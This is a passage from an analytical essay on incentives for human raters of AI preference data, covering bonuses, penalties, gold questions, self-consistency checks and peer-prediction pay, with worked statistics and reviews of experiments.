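The paper gives inconsistent figures for base pay, so it is hard to say whether the improvement was worth the money. It mostly describes a rate of £6 an hour, or 47 pence for the average session of under five minutes, which would make the bonus more than six times the base. In one place it says that people received £6 for completing the study, in which case the bonus would be half the base. On the hourly figure, the bonus cost about £2 per person for two more correct labels out of 100, and the same £2 could have paid four more people to label all 100 photographs.

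Without a bonus, people reached 78.2% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. The basic principal-agent model predicts minimum effort under flat pay, which is too pessimistic here. Some people want to do a job properly, and workers on Prolific, as on MTurk, may also worry that careless work will be rejected.

### Bonuses for subjective judgments

Unlike the factual question of whether an entrance has a step, preference labels often involve taste, so the most relevant experiment may be the one in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015). They collected 68,000 labels on MTurk for four tasks, each with five possible answers. Workers estimated the number of people in a picture, rated how positive or negative a tweet was, picked the word that did not belong in a list, or judged how credible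 a tweet was.

For the first three tasks, the researchers compared ordinary workers with those who had a good record on MTurk, those who had passed a reading test, those who had trained on the task, and those who had done both the test and the training. For each type of worker, one group received flat pay and another could earn a bonus that doubled their pay by closely matching the most common answers of 39 other workers.

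The bonus improved quality for workers who had gone through no serious selection or training, but had a negligible effect on those who had passed the reading test or completed the training. Selection and training had larger and more consistent effects, and a company pays for them once rather than for every label. Developers of preference datasets already select and train their raters, so those raters are more like the workers for whom the bonus did little.

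The credibility task compared different kinds of bonus, all for workers who had passed the test and the training. Paying workers to agree with the majority produced the most agreement with the majority, but it did not bring their judgments significantly closer to those of three librarians the researchers had recruited as experts. The bonus may therefore have made workers better at guessing what other people would say, which is a poor result for a company that wants raters' own preferences. A bonus for predicting other workers' answers produced the least agreement, although Shaw, Horton and Chen had found that method effective.

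Mitra and colleagues could easily have missed a small benefit from the bonus. Each group supplied about 2,000 labels, and the researchers used a strict threshold of p < 0.001 because they made many comparisons. With accuracy around 70%, a comparison of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 6 percentage points, but it would almost always miss one of 2 points, which is roughly the improvement Laux and colleagues found. Mitra and colleagues' tests also treat every label as independent, although 40 workers produced each group's labels. Accounting for that would make a small effect even harder to detect.

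### How researchers choose and report bonuses

Studies of people working with language models have adopted bonuses without much testing. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid participants $5 for completing the task and $0.10 for each correct answer because they wanted them to behave like users who need a correct answer. Each person worked on 12 questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, some alone and some with a chatbot. At one payment per question, the bonus could add at most $1.20.

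Before the main study, Chang and colleagues ran one pilot with 100 workers and no bonus, and another with 60 workers and the bonus. These pilots are weak evidence on whether the bonus raised accuracy, because different people signed up for each one and were not randomly assigned. Splitting the results by subject or by chatbot use produces many comparisons, but they are not independent tests because the same people appear in several of them. The researchers left both pilots out of their main analysis to keep the participants comparable.

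Researchers rarely explain how they choose pay and bonuses. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from AI. Forty-seven of the studies reported both base pay and bonuses, five mentioned only a bonus, and nine gave no details of either. Researchers most often did not say how they had set the base pay. One study gave "relatively" large bonuses to the two people who had earned the most virtual money.

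Kaur and colleagues propose a framework to help researchers choose incentives that match a study's aims, along with a template for reporting those incentives and a public repository for sharing them. They excluded studies aimed at improving a model, which rules out most preference labelling, but the same records would be useful there. A standard form could prevent problems like the conflicting figures for base pay in the wheelchair experiment. Readers can't judge whether a £3 bonus is large without knowing the base pay.

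### The size of a proper test

A company could settle the question for its own raters by offering a bonus to half of them at random. It would need a lot of labels. The usual formula for comparing two percentages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₂ − a₁)²

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracy rates and n is the number of labels in each group. For the rates that Laux and colleagues found, 0.782 and 0.801, the answer is about 7,200 labels per group.

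This assumes that the labels are independent, which isn't true when one person supplies many. A careful rater tends to be careful throughout, so the thirtieth label from one person adds less information than the first label from someone new. If each rater supplies 30 labels and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05, the company must multiply the total by 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. Each group then needs about 17,600 labels, from nearly 600 raters.

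These assumptions can be checked against the wheelchair experiment, where accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. With that much variation and 100 labels from each person, a test needs about 300 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 1.9 points. Laux and colleagues had about 150 per group, which gave them a roughly even chance of detecting it. Some of the variation came from the different instructions, so an experiment with one set of instructions could use fewer people.

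Preference labels would need an even larger test, because careful raters can disagree, which makes any improvement harder to see. Suppose the bonus raises the share of items that raters judge with care from 56.4% to 60.2%. If careful raters always agreed, the share of labels matching their choice would rise from 78.2% to 80.1%, as in the wheelchair experiment. If they split 75 to 25 on every pair, the share matching the majority would rise only from 64.1% to 65.1%. Detecting that smaller increase would take about 40,000 labels per group if the labels were independent, and nearly 100,000 if each rater gave 30 labels with the same correlation as before.

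A company can reduce these numbers by testing on pairs where careful raters nearly always agree, such as a correct answer paired with one that contains a planted error. The result would show whether the bonus makes raters read more carefully, but not whether it changes how they choose between two reasonable answers.

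## What do penalties do?

A rater could be offered $10 for a batch of comparisons plus a $5 bonus for passing a quality check, or $15 minus a $5 penalty for failing it. Both offers pay $15 for a pass and $10 for a fail. In the basic principal-agent model, they lead to the same effort because only the final amounts matter. In practice, people may react differently to the two wordings, and some penalties, such as losing an account, have no equivalent bonus. The experiments on penalties involved typing, key pressing and late pick-ups from day care, not preference labels.

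### Loss aversion and the limit on penalties

People often mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, which economists call loss aversion. De Quidt (2014), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, adds this to the principal-agent model. The worker compares the final payment with the base pay named in the offer, and each dollar below that base counts as λ dollars, where λ (lambda) is greater than 1. For a bonus or penalty of size b, the reward for success is then worth

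2b when the offer describes a bonus, and (1 + λ)b when it describes a penalty.

In both cases, b of the total is the money itself, and the rest is the pleasure of a gain or the avoided pain of a loss. If losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the $5 bonus is worth 10 to the rater and avoiding the $5 penalty is worth 15, so the penalty motivates as strongly as a $7.50 bonus.

The model also predicts that workers will dislike penalty offers. Suppose a rater has an 80% chance of passing, so expected pay is $14 under either offer. Before accounting for effort, the bonus's 80% chance of a $5 gain raises the value of the job from 14 to 18. The penalty's 20% chance of a $5 loss, which counts double, lowers the value from 14 to 12. A company using a penalty would normally have to raise base pay to compensate, and in the model it would then do better with a bonus. The exception is a company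 that already pays more than workers need to accept the job because a pay minimum prevents it from offering less. It can use penalty wording without losing recruits.

A lower limit on pay also caps penalties, since a company usually can't charge workers more than it owes them. Suppose a rater is paid $2 a comparison and can earn $40 an hour by skimming or $12 by reading closely. One comparison in ten is a gold question, a hidden check with a known answer. If skimming amounts to guessing, a skimmer sees two gold questions an hour and misses one. A careful rater who gets 95% right sees 0.6 an hour and misses 0.03. The penalty would have to be about $29 per missed question to cancel the $28 advantage of skimming. If the company can withhold only the $2 for the missed question, skimming still pays far better. To deter it, the company must check more often or put earlier earnings and future work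 at risk.

### Experiments on bonus and penalty wording

De Quidt tested the model on 1,450 MTurk workers. They first typed out 50 distorted strings of characters for flat pay and learned how accurate they had been. A few days later they were offered more of the same work, with the wording and the amounts varied at random. Workers who saw the penalty wording were 25% more likely to accept, the opposite of what the model predicts. Among those who accepted, workers who saw the penalty wording were also about 6% more accurate (0.2 standard deviations). The two groups who accepted had almost identical measured ability, so the penalty wording probably changed workers' effort rather than attracting better typists. Raising fixed pay from $0.50 to $2 improved performance by a similar amount.

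The published version of the paper, de Quidt (2018), reports six online recruitment experiments. None showed that workers disliked penalty offers, and in four the penalty wording increased acceptance. Survey answers in the 2014 version suggest that workers thought the penalty offer "more generous", perhaps because they focused too much on its higher base pay. But penalty wording does not always seem fair. The 2014 version also cites a laboratory experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which sellers shirked more under penalty offers than under equivalent bonuses.

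It is less certain that penalties affect effort. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, paid MTurk workers $1 to alternate between two keys for ten minutes, scoring one point per alternation. Some could earn an extra 40 cents by scoring at least 2,000 points. Others read that they would receive an extra 40 cents but lose it if they scored below 2,000. Workers averaged 2,136 points with the bonus wording and 2,155 with the penalty wording. Each group had more than 500 people, but the standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly −47 to +85 points for the penalty wording's effect relative to the bonus wording. Even doubling the bonus to 80 cents raised the average only to 2,188, so the task was poorly suited to detecting small changes in motivation.

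De Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference in effort between bonus and penalty contracts. This held both when people knew during the task whether they had reached the target and when they found out only at the end, as preference raters usually do. On average, field experiments have found almost no effect from the contract's wording alone, while laboratory experiments have found larger and more variable effects.

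A company can't count on getting better labels by rewording a bonus as a penalty. Shaw, Horton and Chen's penalty for disagreeing with other workers did change results, but it also changed what workers had to do to get paid. De Quidt suggests that workers get used to a new reference point over time, which would make any benefit temporary for preference raters, who may work for months.

### Fines that replace other motives

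A financial penalty can also weaken other reasons for behaving well. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who arrived at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time). The fine ended after twelve weeks.

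| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine changed what parents believed would happen if they were late. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst consequence. Ending the fine did not restore the uncertainty, so parents had no reason to become more punctual.

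The same researchers repeated the experiment with data on individual families. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), lateness again rose after the fine began and stayed high after it ended. It rose most among families who had often been late before.

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a fine that seems to have reduced lateness. In 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. Because the study compares one year with the next, without random assignment, other changes may have contributed to the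 fall.

A platform that charges raters 10 cents per missed gold question could make the same mistake as the Haifa centres. Raters who had been careful because they feared dismissal might conclude that skimming costs only 10 cents. The French case suggests that the platform should explain why errors matter and keep a more serious penalty for persistent carelessness. The comparison is loose because parents are customers, while raters depend on the platform for income.

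### The penalties raters face

When an MTurk customer rejects work, the worker loses the payment and their approval rate falls, which can exclude them from later jobs. DellaVigna and Pope, for example, admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 80% and at least 50 approved tasks. They approved work regardless of effort, but acknowledge that participants may not have trusted them to do so.

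The labour union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), covers many kinds of data work, including some close to preference labelling. For example, one worker at the vendor Telus compares two sets of Google search results side by side and ranks them. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not represent data workers in general. Both groups also campaign for better conditions.

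Many tasks come with an average estimated time, and more than half of the workers who had such limits said the limits were often too short to do the task accurately. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also list losing access to work among the reasons workers struggle financially, and unclear evaluation metrics among the reasons they lack control over their work.

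Refusing to pay for tasks that overrun is harsher than capping paid time. At $20 an hour with a five-minute cap, a rater who takes six minutes still earns $1.67. If the platform withholds pay for overruns, the same rater earns nothing. Under that rule, a rater who notices a doubtful claim after four and a half minutes has a strong reason to ignore it and submit a choice.

In 2026, the Turkish news site bianet published an account of this from a worker it calls Victoria, who had joined an AI lab's project through an unnamed talent broker. She said the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. By her account, the workforce tripled, and her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over her last two weeks. She also said colleagues worried that one poorly rated task would end their contracts. This is one worker's recollection, but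 it shows how the fear of removal can spread among workers who still have their accounts.

A worker wrote on Trustpilot that a platform had closed their account over alleged cheating, which they deny, and left $3,000 of work unpaid, according to a Fast Company report relayed by the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The unpaid amount equals 200 hours' pay at the US survey's median wage of $15 an hour. The review doesn't show whether the accusation was fair.

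Some of these disputes have reached the courts. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement of claims that included unpaid queue time and the misclassification of workers as contractors. The settlement does not establish that the claims were true. Surge AI faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification, which are still allegations.

The wording experiments provide little evidence about penalties such as account closure. They held pay constant, and workers knew the rule before they started. When a platform closes an account, the worker also loses future income, sometimes under a rule they have never seen.

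### Careful raters who fail the check

A penalty also punishes some raters who did nothing wrong. Suppose a careful rater gets each gold question right 95% of the time, and the platform requires ten correct answers out of ten. The chance of passing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four in ten careful raters would fail.

With a lower pass mark, fewer careful raters fail but more careless ones pass. In the effort model of Liu and colleagues, a rater who takes care over half the items and flips a coin on the rest gets 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of gold questions right. The results below hold if answers to different questions are independent.

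| Pass mark | Careful raters who fail | Half-careful raters who pass | Pure guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 40% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 9 out of 10 | 9% | 19% | 1% |
| 8 out of 10 | 1% | 45% | 5% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.1% | 71% | 17% |

Ten questions are enough to catch guessers without punishing many careful raters, but not enough to reliably separate careful raters from half-careful ones. Where most raters are careful, a strict rule mainly punishes careful raters. If a platform has 90 careful raters and 10 half-careful ones, requiring ten correct answers out of ten fails about 46 people, 36 of them careful.

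If one failure closes the account, repeated checks make a careful rater more likely to lose it. With a pass mark of nine, a careful rater tested weekly has a 59% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks. A rule that cancels a whole payment after one error carries a similar risk.

The better solution is to use more gold questions before imposing a serious penalty. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 44, only about 1% of careful raters fail and fewer than 1% of half-careful ones pass. However, the platform has to pay for answers it already knows. At $2 a comparison, checking one rater costs $100 instead of $20, though the platform can spread the questions over several weeks.

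These figures assume that each gold question has a clear answer. Suppose instead that the platform uses preference pairs on which careful raters split 84 to 16, and treats the majority choice as correct. A careful rater then has only a 17% chance of scoring ten out of ten, and the platform penalizes raters for honest disagreement.

### Choosing what the checker wants

A rater who fears a penalty may report what the checker is likely to prefer. Suppose a rater prefers the shorter of two answers but thinks there is a 70% chance that the checker prefers the longer one. The platform checks one label in ten and charges $5 for a mismatch. An honest label has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.7 × $5 = 35 cents, while choosing the longer answer has an expected cost of 15 cents. Misreporting therefore saves the rater 20 cents on average, and reading the answers more carefully does not reduce that incentive.

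A $5 bonus for matching the checker creates the same 20-cent gap. Loss aversion may make a penalty feel worse, but the size of the threat probably matters more. If each detected mismatch carries a 1% chance of losing an account that is owed $3,000, the gap grows to $1.20, more than half the $2 payment for the comparison. If raters all believe that checkers like long answers, they would all make the same systematic error, and a reward model could learn to score long answers highly even if most raters privately preferred short ones.

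Nobody appears to have measured this effect of penalties on preference labels. The closest evidence comes from a study by Mitra and colleagues, which offered a bonus for matching the majority when judging the credibility of tweets. The bonus increased agreement with the majority but did not measurably increase agreement with experts. A company could test for the effect by randomly assigning raters to label the same pairs with or without a penalty, then comparing how often each group chose the longer answer.

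## How can one rater's work be scored when there is no agreed right answer?

Most preference pairs have no answer key, so a company has to score a rater's care in other ways. It can ask an expert to judge the same pairs, show the rater some pairs twice, mix in questions with clear answers, or study the pattern of the rater's choices. It can also score raters against one another, though this has its own problems.

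Luck affects all of these scores. Suppose a company wants to tell a rater who takes care over every item (η = 1) from one who takes care over 80% of them (η = 0.8). It accepts a 5% risk of failing the fully careful rater and a 5% risk of passing the other. If their labels match the standard at rates a₁ and a₀, the number of items it must check is roughly

n = [1.645 × (√(a₀(1 − a₀)) + √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²

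Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples this number.

### An expert's opinion

In an expert check, a manager or senior rater labels a sample of the rater's pairs, and the company counts how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues derive the expected rate from their effort model. The rater chooses answer 1 with probability q = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). Let e be the probability that the expert chooses it. They agree if both choose answer 1 or both choose answer 2, which happens with probability

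qe + (1 − q)(1 − e) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2)

Over many pairs, this averages out to

agreement rate = (1 + cη)/2

where c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2). A pair contributes 0.64 to that average if careful raters and the expert each favour the same answer 90% of the time, but only 0.04 if they each favour it 60% of the time. If the expert leans away from what most raters prefer, the contribution is negative. So c is high when the pairs are clear-cut and the expert shares the rater's preferences.

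With c = 0.3, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and a rater who takes care over 80% of items agrees 62% of the time. Separating them takes about 2,800 items. A value of 0.3 is plausible for real preference data. Raters in Anthropic's early project agreed with researchers about 63% of the time, which fits c = 0.3 if they took care over 87% of their items. In OpenAI's summarisation project the rate was about 77%, so c was at least 0.54. With c = 0.54, the company would still need about 700 items.

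Assessing one rater on 2,800 items would take an expert about 467 hours at 10 minutes a comparison. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that much expert time could have the experts label the data instead. It would then need a way to check the experts.

The comparison needs so many items largely because the expert's own choices are unpredictable. A value of 0.3 would arise, for example, if careful raters split 77 to 23 on each pair and the expert's choice were a random draw from the same split. The company could instead compare the rater with the majority choice of a large panel. The agreement rates would then be 77% and 72%, and about 680 items would be enough, but each item would need labels from the whole panel.

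Liu and colleagues also calculated the lowest combined risk of error that any test could achieve, even one that uses the exact share of careful raters who prefer each answer. They applied this limit to four preference datasets, estimating those shares from existing ratings or from reward models. On three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), it takes 100 to 500 items to bring the risk down to a reasonable level. The fourth, from Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its pairs are clear. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly assessment could therefore mean checking several hundred.

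These figures are lower than 2,800 because they are a best case. For the pairs that split 77 to 23, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 200 items for a combined error risk of 10%. Checking against the majority's choice takes over three times as many, and checking against one expert takes 14 times as many. The datasets are real, but the researchers did not assess any actual raters. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, an AI model, so they don't measure how clear the pairs are to people.

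Scoring more items cannot distinguish a rater with different tastes from one who skips work. A rater who reads everything but has slightly less in common with the expert, so that c is 0.24 instead of 0.3, agrees with the expert 62% of the time, the same as the rater who skipped a fifth of the items. A company that wants people's own preferences would then be penalizing an honest rater for having preferences that differ from the expert's.

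### Asking the same rater twice

A company can keep differences in taste between raters from affecting their scores by comparing each rater's answers with that rater's own earlier ones. Survey designers often ask a question twice to see whether the answer changes. Liu and colleagues propose doing the same with preference pairs and call the method self-consistency monitoring.

In their model, a rater who flips a coin gives the same label twice half the time. A careful rater may also waver, and gives a different label the second time with probability d/2. The overall rate of matching labels is

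η(1 − d/2) + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + (1 − d)η)/2

With d = 0.2, a fully careful rater gives the same label on 90% of repeats, compared with 82% for the 80% rater. The gap is 8 points instead of 3, so about 200 repeats are enough, with a pass mark of around 173 matches.

At $2 a comparison, those repeats cost $400, or 5% of a month's work for a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week. In this model, the repeated items give more information than the expert check whenever 1 − d is greater than c. With d = 0.2, the expert check is better only if c exceeds 0.8, which requires pairs on which careful raters and the expert each favour the same answer about 95% of the time.

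Liu and colleagues simulated the method and found that it often beat the theoretical limit for expert checks, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs are close. It can beat that limit because the limit applies only to tests that use one label per pair. However, they chose the values of d themselves and did not measure how often real raters waver.

The model treats d as constant, but it probably depends on the pairs. Someone with no strong view on two histories of the bed is likely to change their mind more often than someone choosing between a correct answer and a wrong one. If careful raters changed their minds on 30% of repeats (d = 0.6), the company would need about 1,500 repeats instead of 200. It could also mistake uncertainty for carelessness, because a fully careful rater with d = 0.36 gives matching labels 82% of the time, the same rate as the 80% rater with d = 0.2.

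The model also assumes that a rater is either careful both times or careless both times. Attention may vary between showings, especially if the showings are weeks apart. If it varies independently, η in the formula becomes η², and a match rate of 82% implies that the rater is careful on 89% of items rather than 80%. The company would need to know which assumption is more accurate before setting a pass mark.

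A more serious problem is that raters can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score, which beats the careful rater's 90%. If the company pays for consistency, this rater earns the most while barely reading the answers. Raters can also keep a record of their choices and copy them when a pair comes up again.

If a company repeats a pair with the two answers swapped, a rater who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves every time. Swapping doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, and an expert check may miss them too. If the expert prefers the longer answer on 62% of pairs, this rater agrees with the expert as often as one who is careful on 80% of items.

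### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions can catch both shortcuts, provided the better answer is sometimes the shorter one and sometimes on the right. They require pairs of answers on which almost every careful rater would agree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements. The better answer must be clear, because otherwise a wrong choice might reflect taste rather than carelessness. The question must also look like the ordinary ones, or raters can spot it and be careful only on gold questions.

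The researchers find candidates with a reward model. It scores both answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability P that people would prefer answer 1. The certainty of the pair is

2 × |P − 1/2|

which is 0 when the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance and 0.98 when it gives one of them 99%. The company uses the pairs with the highest certainty, ideally after people have checked them. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using from a few tens to about a hundred questions.

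They tested this selection method on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. The results were similar for two other reward models. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, records GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

If careful raters get 95% of gold questions right, the 80% rater gets 86% right, and it takes about 110 questions to tell them apart. The table compares gold questions with the other checks.

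| What the company compares the label with | Fully careful rater matches | 80% careful rater matches | Items needed for 5% error each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's label (c = 0.3) | 65% | 62% | About 2,800 |
| The known majority choice on the same pairs | 77% | 72% | About 680 |
| The rater's own second label (d = 0.2) | 90% | 82% | About 200 |
| A gold answer that careful raters give 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | About 110 |

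All these numbers come from the effort model, which does not include cheating and is based on the assumption that raters take as much care over gold questions as over other questions.

Gold questions chosen by a reward model include only pairs it already scores with confidence. They leave out the difficult pairs, which developers largely collect preference labels to train it on. A rater who skims may pass a gold question by noticing that one answer is rude, then miss an invented citation in an ordinary pair. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, the longer answer will win in many of the pairs it scores most confidently, so a rater who picks by length will also pass.

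The reward model may also be wrong even when its confidence is high. A match rate just above 90% means that the model disagrees with the recorded label on nearly a tenth of the pairs. Some of those labels are probably careless mistakes, but others may reflect a real preference that the model missed. If a tenth of the answer key were wrong, a careful rater would lose about 5 marks on a 50-question check, so it makes sense for people to screen the questions first.

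### Recognising and sharing gold questions

Raters can also learn which questions are gold, because the company tends to show the same ones to many people. In 2018, Checco, Bates and Demartini described an attack on gold questions by cooperating crowdworkers. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that systems with few gold questions are especially vulnerable.

Raters could easily identify gold questions by comparing the items they were shown. Suppose a project has 100,000 ordinary pairs and 50 gold questions, and each rater sees every gold question plus 1,000 ordinary pairs chosen at random. Two raters will have about 60 items in common, of which 50 are gold. If a third joins them, the chance that even one ordinary pair appears on all three lists is only about 10%, so they can identify the gold questions almost perfectly. They can then answer those carefully and the rest at random.

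The company can make it harder for raters to share gold questions by using a large pool, giving each rater a different selection and retiring old questions. Using a reward model to select candidates makes new ones easier to find, though people still have to check them. Repeated pairs are harder to share because each rater can have a different set, but a rater can still recognise them from memory or their own notes.

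### The experiment on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 raters from Prolific, in one of the few direct experiments on preference labelling. Each rater chose the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were gold questions. Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus worth half as much by getting both gold questions right. Raters read in the task description that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

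The two gold questions looked like any other pair to 45 raters. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select to get the bonus. Surveys often use instructions like this to check whether people are reading. The researchers then compared raters' accuracy on the other seven questions.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of raters who got at least one wrong | Gap |
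|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying good raters, but the evidence for this is weak. One question out of seven is worth 14 points, so the larger gap is about four-fifths of a question and the smaller one is half a question. The gaps differ by 4.1 points, and that difference would have a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone, even if raters had split between passing and failing in the proportions that give the most precise comparison.

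Two gold questions are also too few to assess an individual. Someone flipping a coin gets both right a quarter of the time. In the simplest version of the effort model, where raters who take care always get gold questions right, someone who takes care on half the items and guesses on the rest passes 56% of the time. So quite a few careless raters could have earned the bonus.

In one of the two pairs with added instructions, the user asks how to make an ex feel bad through social media. One answer advises against it, and the other suggests posting negative comments. The added instruction was to choose the harmful answer, although the task was to choose the safer one. A rater who compared the answers carefully but overlooked the instruction would have failed the check. This could help explain why failing it was a weaker sign of poor work.

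The ordinary-looking questions may also have had an advantage because they tested raters' judgment of safety, as did the seven questions used to measure accuracy. People with an unusual idea of what is safe would tend to do badly on both, however carefully they read. An instruction to select a particular response mainly tests attention. The larger gap may therefore partly reflect differences in judgment rather than effort.

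The experiment tests whether gold questions detect poor work. It can't show how much the bonus improved the work, because all 90 raters could earn it and there was no comparison group that answered the same questions without a bonus. The results don't apply to pairs where people reasonably disagree, because the researchers had also filtered the seven other questions with a reward model, keeping only those where it gave the previously preferred answer more than a 90% chance.

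### Inferring care from choices between two models

Gold questions and repeats are impractical when the raters are ordinary users asking their own questions. *Users as Annotators* proposes using the side-by-side comparisons that chatbots such as ChatGPT occasionally show, with one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Users who click at random will choose the stronger model's answer half the time, and attentive users should choose it more often.

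Let μ (the Greek letter mu) be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's answer. A user with attentiveness η chooses that answer with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user who pays attention to 80% of comparisons chooses it 69% of the time. By the same standard as before, telling these two users apart takes about 950 choices. If the models are so unequal that μ is 0.98, it takes only about 60. The company only has to record which model each user chose, without analysing the questions or answers.

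An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and uses this to estimate how attentive each one is. It then updates the overall estimate and repeats the process until the results stop changing much. The company can then discard feedback from users who appear inattentive.

The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and coin flips decided the rest. The researchers kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model directly on their preferences. They then measured the model's win rate, which is how often people or an automated judge would prefer its answers to those of the untrained model. The win rate should be 50% if training has no effect.

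With μ at 0.98, filtering raised the win rate from 58% to 64%, and with μ at 0.74, from 60% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering left the win rate unchanged at 59%. At that value, attentive and inattentive users choose each side equally often, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart.

A large difference between the models makes careless users easier to detect, but it may also make the pairs less useful as training data. *Users as Annotators* cites earlier work suggesting that training suffers when the rejected answers are too weak.

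The method also needs a value for μ. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be attentive to every comparison if μ is 0.6, or to only a fifth of them if μ is 1. The researchers suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. If 40 labels gave an estimate of 0.74, the 95% range would still run from about 0.60 to 0.88. Within that range, a user who chooses the stronger model 65% of the time could be attentive to anywhere from 39% to all of the comparisons. An error in μ would not change the ranking of users who have made the same number of choices, so the company could still discard the bottom fifth. But the error could easily put a fixed pass mark in the wrong place.

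Even the ranking may be unfair if μ varies between users. Someone who mostly asks easy questions, which both models answer well, might prefer the stronger model only 55% of the time despite reading every answer. If the company assumes μ is 0.74 for everyone, this user appears to pay attention to 21% of comparisons. A user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would also look careless. The researchers suggest grouping similar users or taking their questions into account. However, their main tests did not include differences in taste, because the simulated users all shared one reward model's preferences.

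*Users as Annotators* mentions credit points or badges as possible rewards for attentive feedback. These would give users a reason to guess which answer came from the stronger model. If that model usually wrote longer answers, users could earn rewards by choosing the longer answer without reading either one.

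## Can raters be paid for agreeing with one another?

A company without an answer key can give two raters the same pair of responses and pay both a bonus if they choose the same one. Economists call this rule output agreement. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two strangers described the same picture and scored when their words matched. The rule needs no experts and is easy to explain, but it can pay raters to hide what they think. Proposed fixes come mostly from theory, and the experiments on people have used games, surveys and forecasts rather than preference labels.

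### Why a matching bonus fails

Suppose a company pays raters $1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague. A rater prefers the shorter of two histories of the bed but expects 70% of other raters to choose the longer one. This rater can expect to earn an average of 30 cents for an honest label and 70 cents for choosing the longer history. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but is more likely to match others by writing "lynx", because few of them would know the species.

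When raters are paid for agreeing with one another, the weakest condition known to make honesty stable is that raters, whatever they prefer, believe others are more likely to share that preference than to hold any other. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) calls this condition self-dominating. It fails when raters expect to be outvoted.

The bonus also rewards raters for not reading. If every rater clicks on the first answer shown, they all match and collect the full dollar. Careful raters work longer and earn less, because they match only 82% of the time on pairs that split them 90 to 10. Once everybody clicks on the first answer, a rater who starts reading will only cause mismatches. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. This equilibrium is uninformative because the labels don't depend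 on the content of the answers.

*Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017) points out that labels on a single item are not enough to guarantee honesty. The company must also know what raters believe, ask them for more information, or use each rater's labels on several items.

### Scoring a forecast of other raters' labels

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed one fix, called peer prediction. The company treats each label as a forecast of another rater's choice and pays the rater according to how accurate that forecast is.

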